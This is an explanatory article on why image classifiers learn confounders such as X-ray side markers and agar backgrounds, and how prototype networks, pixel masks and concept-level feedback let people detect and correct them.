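# Removing and splitting image concepts with human feedback

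## Why image classifiers learn confounders, and how prototypes expose them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a bird species or a diagnosis. Developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical weights until its answers agree with the labels. The procedure does not distinguish features that define a label from features that just happen to appear with it. Researchers have built classifiers whose features a person can inspect one by one. They can repair bad features by removing those the model should not use and splitting those that combine two things.

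In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that recognised the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Like the earlier groups, they trained the networks on images of sick and healthy patients from different places. The positive images were 408 radiographs from 262 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images were 112,120 radiographs from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two collections was therefore also a difference between sick and healthy patients. Janizek, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, said in an account by its Allen School of computer science (2021) that a system trained on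 such a dataset can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

DeGrave and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the same two collections but between 0.70 and 0.76 on radiographs from elsewhere, losing about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. That range includes a second experiment, in which the team trained networks on a dataset with positives and negatives from the same region of Spain. They expected this dataset to have fewer accidental differences, but the networks trained on it failed on the first dataset in much the same way.

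To see which features were responsible, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, image corners and the small markers that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the collections. The team then swapped the markers between a negative and a positive radiograph. The log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even. For the positive image they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a confident positive. Only a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. One pair of images is weak evidence alone, but the team also trained a generative network to turn negative radiographs into convincing positives and back, and its edits frequently added or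 deleted markers.

The side marker is a *concept*, a visual feature that a model uses and a person can recognise, as are a wing, a branch and a patch of cloudy lung. The marker is also a *confounder*, also called a spurious concept or shortcut. A confounder goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so a model that relies on it fails elsewhere. Some confounders are hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a study of COVID-19 X-ray collections, found that image sharpness and contrast alone were enough to tell positive from negative images in one popular dataset, COVIDx, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Methods that rely on a person pointing at a feature can do little about contrast, because a person cannot draw a box around it.

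### Why test accuracy hides the fault

Researchers usually test a classifier's accuracy on images they set aside before training. If the side markers differ between sick and healthy patients in the training images, they also differ in the test images, so the better the network learns this confounder, the higher its test accuracy.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* shows how well a classifier could score by recognising only which hospital system a radiograph came from. Its test set pooled radiographs from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Ranking each patient by their hospital system's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on the same test set and 0.815 at a third site in Indiana.

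Testing on data from another hospital catches the side markers, but it doesn't catch every confounder. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well on radiographs from unfamiliar hospitals as on those from familiar ones. They also found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their two datasets. An outside test can therefore miss a shortcut that relies on any of these. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease.

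More recent results look much better. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, networks trained on one large collection lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on two others. The training data came from a single source, which avoided the worst case, where all the sick patients come from one place and all the healthy patients from another. The small drop is evidence against that kind of collapse, but it can't rule out a confounder that all three collections share.

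Changing the network does little to stop a classifier from learning confounders. Simpler models showed the same gap in DeGrave and colleagues' tests, and Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that architecture had a limited effect compared with the sizable effect of better data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more images of the same sort does not necessarily help. When better data is unavailable, the remaining option is to inspect what the model has learned and correct it. This is slow with saliency maps, because each one covers a single image and someone has to notice the pattern across many. Janizek warned in the Allen School account that a model may seem fine on a handful of X-rays and show its problems only over a large number.

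### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), a classifier that computes its answer from a fixed list of viewable parts. They first tried it on photographs of 200 bird species.

A convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, first turns the photograph into a grid of vectors. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is 7 by 7. Each of the 49 vectors, called an *embedding*, describes one patch of the photograph with 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the configuration. Training is meant to bring the embeddings of similar kinds of patches close together.

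Alongside the grid, the model stores a set of *prototypes* (short for part-prototypes), which are learned vectors that each respond to one kind of image patch. People view a prototype by looking at the patches it matches best. In ProtoPNet, a prototype has the same number of entries as a patch embedding, so the distance between the two can be measured. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all.

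The match between a patch and a prototype depends only on the distance *d* between their vectors. The *activation* is a number saying how strong the match is:

$$\text{activation} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the activation finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a perfect match (*d*² = 0) gives an activation of log 10,000, or 9.21. At *d*² = 1 the activation is 0.69, and at *d*² = 4 it is 0.22. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat further out, so a near-copy gets a much higher activation than a vague resemblance, which gets almost none.

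Each prototype now has 49 activations, one per patch, and the model keeps only the highest. This step, called max-pooling, reduces the image to one number per prototype. It also makes small confounders easy for the model to pick up, because a prototype for a text label will have much the same activation whichever corner of the X-ray the label is in, and normal lung elsewhere in the image doesn't lower it.

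The *final layer* is linear. For each class, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, which give the prediction. Chen and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, where the prototype for that species' head has an activation of 6.499 and the one for its wing 4.392. With ε as above, those correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012, which are very close matches. With weights of 1, the head and the wing would together add 10.9 to the woodpecker score.

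Adding prototypes reduced accuracy only modestly. Across six base networks, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and on two of the six it was slightly more accurate. These figures are for photographs cropped to the bird, which removes much of the background where a confounder could appear.

### How the prototypes come to match what they match

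Chen and colleagues train the model in stages. They begin by holding the final layer fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class, while they adjust the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The quantity to minimise is the ordinary classification error (cross-entropy) plus weighted versions of two further terms, a clustering loss and a separation loss:

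$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

Here *z* runs over the patch embeddings of training image *i*, and *P* with subscript *y*ᵢ is the set of prototypes for that image's class. The clustering loss is low when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss is low when every image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes.

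Suppose a ProtoPNet is trained on the COVID-19 data, and one prototype of the positive class comes to represent a style of side marker that appears only in the positive collection. Every positive image with that marker has a patch very close to the prototype, while no negative image has a patch near it. This lowers both losses and the classification error. No term in the training objective favors diseased lung over the marker, and a crisp printed letter is probably easier to match.

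Next comes *projection*. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\|z-p_j\|$$

where *Z*ⱼ is the set of all patch embeddings from that class. From then on the prototype is the embedding of an actual piece of an actual photograph, which someone can cut out and look at. Moving the prototypes could in principle spoil the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up, though the guarantee is a loose one. With ten prototypes per class their formula asks for a lead of at least 13.9, more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together at weights of 1.

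The last step adjusts only the weights of the final layer, and penalises any weight that links a prototype to a class other than its own. Most of those weights shrink from −0.5 to about zero. The scores then depend mainly on what a picture contains, and much less on what it lacks, as in "this has no sparrow's head, so it may be a woodpecker".

Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes represented background, and that the nearest training patches of these prototypes usually came from a mixture of classes. They used this pattern to prune such prototypes automatically. The rule works for background that is useless for telling species apart. But it misses the background that acts as a confounder, such as open sea behind a seabird, because background that goes with one species has nearest patches from a single class. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging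 of Part-Prototype Networks*, report prototypes of such confounders, including text on lung X-rays and patches of sky, sea or foliage in bird photographs.

### What PIP-Net changes

ProtoPNet's losses push all images of a class towards the same few prototypes, whether or not the images look alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a toy clip-art task in which two children are happy when the picture has a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog, but a model like ProtoPNet can learn a single prototype that matches both, since both mean "happy". The losses encourage this more when the number of prototypes is small.

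PIP-Net keeps the grid of patches, the max-pooling and the linear final layer, but drops the distances. Each channel of the convolutional output, meaning each position in the patch vectors, serves as one prototype, and its learned vector is the set of weights that produces the channel. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version with 768 prototypes. A softmax over the channels makes the 768 values at each patch add up to 1, so one value can rise only if others fall. Ideally, one prototype gets a value near 1 and the rest get almost nothing. After max-pooling, every prototype has an activation between 0 and 1. An image with the activations 0.9, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 contains the first, fifth and sixth prototypes and hardly any of the others.

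Before using any class labels, Nauta and colleagues train the network to assign the same prototype to the same patch in two altered copies of an image. They choose alterations that a person would say leave the content unchanged. This training ties the prototypes to appearance as well as to class. A second loss term keeps the network from using one prototype for every patch.

PIP-Net also lets any number of classes share a prototype, whereas in ProtoPNet a wing prototype belongs to one species. The final layer's weights can't be negative, and over 99% of them can end up at zero, so each class's score is a short sum of positive contributions, which Nauta and colleagues compare to a scoring sheet. A picture that contains none of the prototypes gets a low score for every class, which a user can read as "none of these".

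When classes share prototypes, one bad prototype can add to the scores of several classes, but a person needs to judge it only once. The design needs no annotations beyond the image labels. It was used on images of birds and cars before *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) applied it to medical images.

### What a person sees

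ProtoPNet shows each prototype as a rectangle cut from the training photograph that supplied it. To find the rectangle, the software computes the prototype's activation at each of the 49 positions, stretches that small map to the size of the photograph, and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the same map as a heatmap laid over the photograph. When the model classifies a new image, the user also sees a rectangle around the patch in it that best matches the prototype, along with the activation and its weight in the final layer.

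A single image patch is often not enough to show what a prototype matches. If the patch shows a wingtip against blue sky, the prototype might match the wingtip, the sky, or the edge between them. Comparing patches from different photographs usually shows which. If every patch has sky and half of them have no bird, the prototype matches sky. Chen and colleagues show rows of such patches for a few of their prototypes, including one whose nearest patches are all heads of black-footed albatrosses and another with yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. PIP-Net explanations use the ten training patches with the highest activation. Researchers disagree about whether the displayed patches always reflect what the model responds to.

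Prototypes can make a confounder easy to see. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier whose training photographs of one species, the crested auklet, all contain a blue square. The model learns a prototype for the square. It then misses auklets without a square and mistakes an albatross with a square for an auklet. Because the class score depends on the image only through the prototype activations, the square can affect the score only by activating a prototype, and a person who inspects all the prototypes will come across that one.

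Someone who goes through the list may find two different faults. The first is a prototype that shows a confounder. Its patches all show the same thing, such as a branch or a text label. Spotting this takes some knowledge of the subject, because someone who can't read radiographs would find a letter on one no more suspicious than a shadow. The natural remedy is to make the model stop using the prototype, which Bontempelli and colleagues do by retraining.

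A prototype may also mix features, like the one for sun and dog. PIP-Net makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because its training compares two copies of the same patch and doesn't directly penalize different-looking patches that share a prototype. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) show a PIP-Net prototype whose patches combine throats and heads of different colours, and they call such a prototype inconsistent. Anyone can see that its patches don't belong together, even without knowing about birds. But the throat and the head may each be a good reason to name the species, and deleting the prototype would remove both, so Michalski and colleagues split it in two.

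## Early work that corrected explanations pixel by pixel

One of the first systems that let people correct a classifier through its explanations worked on text. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, a program that resembles an email client and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. The program shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects the classifier by editing those reasons, an approach they call *explanatory debugging*.

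EluciDebug explains its predictions by showing the words they are based on. A panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a pair of bars showing how strongly the word points to each of the two folders. Users can drag a bar up or down, delete a word or add one, and the predictions change immediately.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that started with only ten labelled messages. Forty of them had the full program, and the other 37 could only label messages. People with the full program deleted on average 7.4 of the ten starting words and added 34.5 of their own. Their classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.85, against 0.77 for the others, though they had labelled 47 messages each and the others 182. They also scored 52% higher on a test about how the classifier worked. But when the researchers recalculated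 the F1 scores using every word in the labelled messages as a feature, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. So plentiful labels can make up for missing explanations, but they help much less against a confounder, because new images from the same source usually contain it too.

A word means roughly the same thing in every message, so deleting it once corrects the classifier for the whole collection. But the pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a beak in the next. The first methods for images therefore used *pixel-level feedback*, in which a person draws a mask on one image to mark which of its pixels should or should not matter.

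### A penalty on the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the mask into the training objective. For image *n*, the mask entry *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if pixel *d* should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The explanation they compare it with is the *input gradient*, which measures how much the model's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

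$$L=-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error, where ŷ is the probability the model gives to class *k* and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The second sums the squared gradients on the masked pixels, and the third keeps the model's weights θ small. An image without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so people can mask any number of images.

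An example with two pixels shows what the penalty does. Let each pixel run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The first belongs to the object, and the second to a swatch in the corner that happens to match the label in training. The model multiplies the pixels by two weights, adds the results to get *s*, and gives class A the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty comes to *w*(1 − 2*p*), where *w* is that pixel's weight. Two possible models compare as follows on a training image of class A with both pixels white:

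| Weights (object, swatch) | Probability of class A | Classification error | Squared gradient on swatch | Probability of class A if the swatch turns black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 8.36 | 0.119 |
| 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.982 |

Both models fit the label equally well, and the penalty on large weights slightly favours the bad model, whose squared weights add up to 10, compared with 16 for the good one. A mask on the second pixel adds 8.36 times λ₁ to the bad model's loss and nothing to the good model's. Training then shifts weight from the swatch to the object.

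λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally set such numbers by checking accuracy on held-out images, and those images contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. If it is much too high, the labels have too little effect on training and the model's predictions are no better than random guesses. They also penalise the use of masked pixels instead of deleting them, because a person's mask may be imprecise.

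Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained without masks classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. The same network scored 96% on ordinary digits. When they masked the square in every training image, accuracy on the test images rose to that level.

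Masking every image is a lot of work, and a smaller experiment suggests it isn't always necessary. Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about the top row. Without masks, their networks always learned the corner rule. About 1,000 masks over the corners, on 5% of the images, made a network switch to the top-row rule. When they included the masked images in every training batch, 50 were enough. Every mask covered the same four corners, though, so the result is weak evidence about confounders that move around.

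They also tried a method that involved a person only at the end. They trained a model, automatically masked the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained another model to rely on different pixels. They repeated these steps, and an expert could then choose among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy, but by the last round the models were using the squares again in some cases.

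### Turning a correction into new images

The gradient penalty works only with models that have gradients. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed CAIPI, a method that works with any classifier. They also named the general approach *explanatory interactive learning*, in which the model shows explanations, a person corrects them, and training updates the model to match the corrections.

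CAIPI starts with a few labelled images and a large pool of unlabelled ones. In each round it picks an informative image from the pool, typically one the classifier is unsure about. It shows a person the image, the predicted label and LIME's explanation of the prediction. LIME varies parts of the image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to rank the parts by influence.

The person's feedback depends on whether the classifier's label and explanation are correct. If both are correct, the classifier is right for the right reasons and needs no feedback. If the label is incorrect, the classifier is wrong for the wrong reasons, and the person corrects only the label. If the label is correct but the explanation is not, the classifier is what Teso and Kersting call right for the wrong reasons. Systems that ask only for labels can't use images of this kind, because their labels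 need no correction. In CAIPI, the person marks the parts of the image that the explanation wrongly shows as relevant.

CAIPI then makes several copies of the image, keeping the label but altering the marked part. It can fill that part with random values, replace it with an alternative, or paste in the same part from another image of the same class. CAIPI adds the copies to the training set and retrains the classifier before the next round begins.

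When every photograph of a crested auklet contains a blue square, someone marks the square and CAIPI adds copies of the photographs with random pixels in its place. A classifier that depends on the square gets these copies wrong, so training pushes it towards the bird. Pasting in a patch from another auklet photograph wouldn't help, because that patch would also be blue. But the square still appears only with auklets, since none of the copies shows another species with one, so the classifier may still treat it as evidence of an auklet.

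Teso and Kersting tested the copies on a harder decoy collection, with 70,000 images of fashion products in ten classes. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it to 85%, about the same as the gradient penalty. A program, rather than a person, supplied a perfect correction for every training image, so these figures are closer to a best case than to what a human annotator would achieve.

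How well the corrections work also depends on the classifier. On Ross and colleagues' coloured images, they had little effect on a standard support vector machine, because it could fit the corrected data while still using both rules. A version designed to rely on few features shifted clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favoured.

In a separate study of trust, Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated classifier that learned to sort black-and-white images of nine pixels. Its predictions were the same in every session, but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the correct pixels and fell to 12% when they didn't. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that people notice when a correct answer is reached for a bad reason, at least in images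 this small.

### Sugar beet leaves and the jelly under them

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to a real scientific problem with an unintended confounder. They wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet, from images of small leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 504 of them from healthy plants. The team used both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range.

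A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy. This is the average of its accuracy on healthy samples and its accuracy on diseased ones, so guessing gives 50%. The team found the score suspiciously high and drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which shows which regions of an image contribute most to a prediction. For diseased samples the heatmaps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under diseased leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

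A plant biologist examined the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The team turned her judgement into a mask for each sample, covering everything except leaf tissue, and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' loss. This version penalises gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which has a lower resolution than the input image. After retraining, the heatmaps highlighted the leaves and, for diseased samples, often the spots.

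The team had no images without the confounder, so they made some by painting over the background of the test images with a uniform average. They took this average from the backgrounds of the training images in one version and from the whole training images in the other.

| Hyperspectral test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
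| Background replaced by average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by average of full images | 50% | 82% |

The uncorrected network did no better than guessing in the last row, so its 99% depended heavily on the agar. The correction helped a great deal, but the corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may have still relied partly on the agar, or the painted images may have been too different from its training images.

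The method worked less well on colour images. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 88% or 89% (the text and the table disagree) to 87%, but Schramowski and colleagues couldn't get the network to ignore the background fully with any penalty strength from 0.1 to 1,000. A penalty can discourage the network from using a confounder, but the network needs another signal to use instead. They attribute the failure to a lack of such signal in the leaf, since the hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour image doesn't record.

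Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a classifier of everyday photographs that had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the lower left corner. After the correction, its heatmaps moved off the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Only horse photographs in this dataset have the tag, so a model that stops using it loses an easy clue and can look worse on a conventional test.

### Masks for prototypes

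All the networks so far needed a separate tool to explain them. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) applied masks to a relative of ProtoPNet, in which the explanation is part of the calculation. The model first classifies the edge of a breast lesion in a mammogram, called the mass margin, as clearly defined (circumscribed), fuzzy (indistinct) or spiky (spiculated). It then uses the scores for these types to predict whether the lesion is malignant.

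Barnett and colleagues started with an ordinary ProtoPNet. It was accurate on validation images, but its prototypes matched regions that were medically irrelevant to the answer. The usual remedy is more data, but they had only 1,136 images from 484 patients, so a radiologist on the team marked the lesion margin in detail on 30 of the images.

The training objective includes an added term for the marked images. This term penalises a prototype for activating outside the region the radiologist marked if the prototype belongs to the image's class, and for activating anywhere in the image if it belongs to another class. A spiculated-margin prototype can therefore match the spikes of a spiculated lesion without penalty, but it should not match the healthy tissue beside them or anything in an image of a circumscribed lesion. Images without detailed marks still contribute to the rest of the objective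 through their labels.

IAIA-BL's penalty acts directly on the activations that produce the class scores, while the penalty in Ross and colleagues' method acts on a gradient, which describes the model only near one particular image. IAIA-BL also averages the few highest activations of each prototype to get a single number, instead of keeping only the maximum. Barnett and colleagues credit this change with a large gain in performance.

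Barnett and colleagues report that the masks improved both IAIA-BL's predictions and its explanations, and that the model classified margins at least as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data. They intend it as an aid for radiologists, who can check which part of the lesion the model matched and overrule it. Bontempelli and colleagues later compared their own method with IAIA-BL.

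### What one mask can say about other images

The main objection to all these methods is that each mask applies to only one image. It records where the irrelevant pixels are, but not what they show, so masking a grey square in the lower left of one picture doesn't cover a grey square in the upper right of the next. In the sugar beet study, the biologist described the problem in one sentence, but the team had to convert it into a mask for every sample. That was feasible because the background is everything that isn't leaf. Masking a branch that appears in different places across thousands of bird photographs would take much more work. Schramowski and colleagues themselves call the annotation time-consuming and say the number of corrections needed is an open question.

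Ross and colleagues wanted separate masks for different images because a single mask for the whole dataset works only if a pixel is relevant in every image or in none, which is rarely true of photographs. A mask can also affect images it wasn't drawn on, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. This probably explains how 30 marked mammograms could be enough for IAIA-BL, which uses the same prototypes for every image. But the training objective doesn't guarantee that a correction will carry over to other images, so someone has to check.

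*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods under the same conditions. It describes explanatory interactive learning as four steps: selecting images, explaining predictions, obtaining feedback and revising the model. This scheme allows broader feedback, such as a rule never to use the shape of a certain object, but all six methods tested take masks. The comparison therefore shows how well masks work but does not answer the objection to them.

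Three of the methods are the original gradient penalty, its Grad-CAM version and CAIPI's altered copies. *Right for Better Reasons* replaces input gradients, which it criticises as only an approximation of how the model decides, with influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples. CDEP penalises yet another kind of explanation. HINT works the other way round and rewards the model for using the regions a person marks as relevant. The test accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

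| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy fashion | Skin lesions (ISIC19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Input gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| *Right for Better Reasons* | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Trained without the confounder | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |

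Every method removed most of the damage on the digits. HINT did not help on the fashion images, which fits a warning from Friedrich and colleagues that rewarding a model for using the right region doesn't necessarily stop it from also using the wrong one. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions. The two decoy collections, digits and fashion images, contain artificial squares in the corners, so the good results come from the easier kind of confounder.

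Friedrich and colleagues also used three explanation tools to measure how strongly each model's explanations still focused on the confounder. They reported this as a wrong-reason score, where lower is better. On the digits, the input gradient penalty cut the score from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME. On the skin lesions, the LIME score fell only from 63.6% to 58.9%. Training against one explanation tool makes that tool's map look clean, so the map is poor evidence of whether the model has stopped using the confounder. Five of the 54 scores went up, which contradicts the claim that every method lowered them on every dataset.

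More recent work still uses masks but tries to make them easier to produce or to tolerate errors in them. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) compares CAIPI with the gradient penalty on photographs of people. It takes its masks from existing segmentations of the relevant regions, so nobody has to draw a correction. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), a second network learns to produce the masks during training, and these worked better than fixed masks from a general-purpose segmentation program. Learning the masks saves labour, but they could easily include a confounder, because it also predicts the label. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports better results than earlier methods on all its datasets, particularly with noisy annotations. Its claim still depends on someone having correctly identified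 the shortcut and drawn accurate masks around it.

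## The first methods to take feedback on concepts

A mask marks places in an image, so it can't separate two features that occupy the same place. In ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A simple network reached 100% accuracy in training and 23% on the test images. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, drew a heatmap for a zero that the network had classified as a nine. The zero had the colour of the training nines, and the heatmap highlighted the digit itself, which is the correct region. Masking those pixels would have hidden the shape along with the colour.

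The person wants to give the correction "never use colour". This is *concept-level feedback*, a judgement of a concept that is meant to apply to every image in which the concept appears. It only works if the model has parts that represent concepts, so that a judgement about grey or about branches can change the corresponding part. One judgement can replace several masks, and Bontempelli and colleagues point out that people can give it by clicking.

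Researchers had already tried this on text and other sequences. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which classifies a sequence, such as a restaurant review, by its similarity to stored examples. Users can create, revise or delete the examples, and in one test 13 revisions and five deletions barely changed accuracy. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) showed crowd workers word clouds of the phrases that activate each feature of a text classifier, then switched off the features that the workers' answers marked as irrelevant or misused. This reduced gender bias in a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses, but increased it in one that detected abusive language. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced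 iProto-TREX, which let users remove, add or replace prototype sentences, or suggest a replacement and state how certain they were of it.

### Rules about objects and their attributes

Stammer and colleagues built an image classifier in two parts. The first part, the concept module, separates the picture into objects and describes them in a table, with a row for each object and columns for shape, size, colour, material and position. A large grey cube gets a 1 under "large", "grey" and "cube" and a 0 under the other sizes, colours and shapes. The second part, the reasoning module, predicts the class from the table alone.

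To explain a prediction, the software estimates how much each entry in the table contributed to it. This can show that the cube's grey color mattered, whereas a heatmap would show only that the cube did. The concept module also records where it found each object, so the user can see which cube a row describes.

The user's rule becomes a mask over the table. For "never use grey", the mask is 1 in the grey column of every row and 0 everywhere else. Training then adds the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to table entries instead of pixels. One rule supplies the mask for every training image, because the grey column stays in the same place wherever a grey cube appears in the picture. Users can also restrict a rule to a class or a single image, or give a positive rule, such as "class 1 has a large cube". For positive rules, training penalises the squared difference between the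 model's explanation and a table with a 1 for each attribute in the rule.

To test the method, Stammer and colleagues needed images in which the confounder shares its pixels with something that matters. They generated CLEVR-Hans, a collection of artificial scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images:

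| Class | What defines it | Confounder in training and validation images | Same object in test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | Any colour |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | Metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | Unchanged |

The larger version has seven classes, four of them with confounders, and some of its rules involve counting objects or comparing their positions.

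No people took part. For an ordinary convolutional network, a program supplied perfect masks of the objects that define each class. For the two-part model, it supplied the complete rule for each class. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Model and feedback | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Seven classes, validation | Seven classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, none | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
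| Ordinary network, masks | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Two-part model, none | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Two-part model, class rules | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Masks helped on the seven classes but hardly helped on the three, which makes sense because the confounder in the three classes was the colour of the object that the masks train the network to use. Without feedback, the two-part model still scored 17 points lower on test images of the three classes than on validation images, so describing a scene in symbols doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning confounders.

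The feedback that raised accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3% contained the full definition of every class. Someone who can write that down has already solved most of the problem the reasoning module is supposed to solve. A second experiment was closer to real use, with "never use grey" as the only rule. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, much less than the variation between runs. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. One possible reason is that the rule did not forbid using the metal sphere, so the model may have relied on it more.

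The bigger limitation is that a rule can mention only concepts that have a column in the table. Stammer and colleagues had trained the concept module beforehand on the original CLEVR scenes, using the correct attributes of every object. To use the method on bird photographs, someone would have to think of branches, foliage and blue squares in advance and label them in many pictures, but a confounder is often something nobody thought of. The concept module also has to identify the attributes correctly. When Stammer and colleagues gave the reasoning module the true attributes, the corrected model's test accuracy was nearly perfect, so the concept module's mistakes probably account for much of the remaining error.

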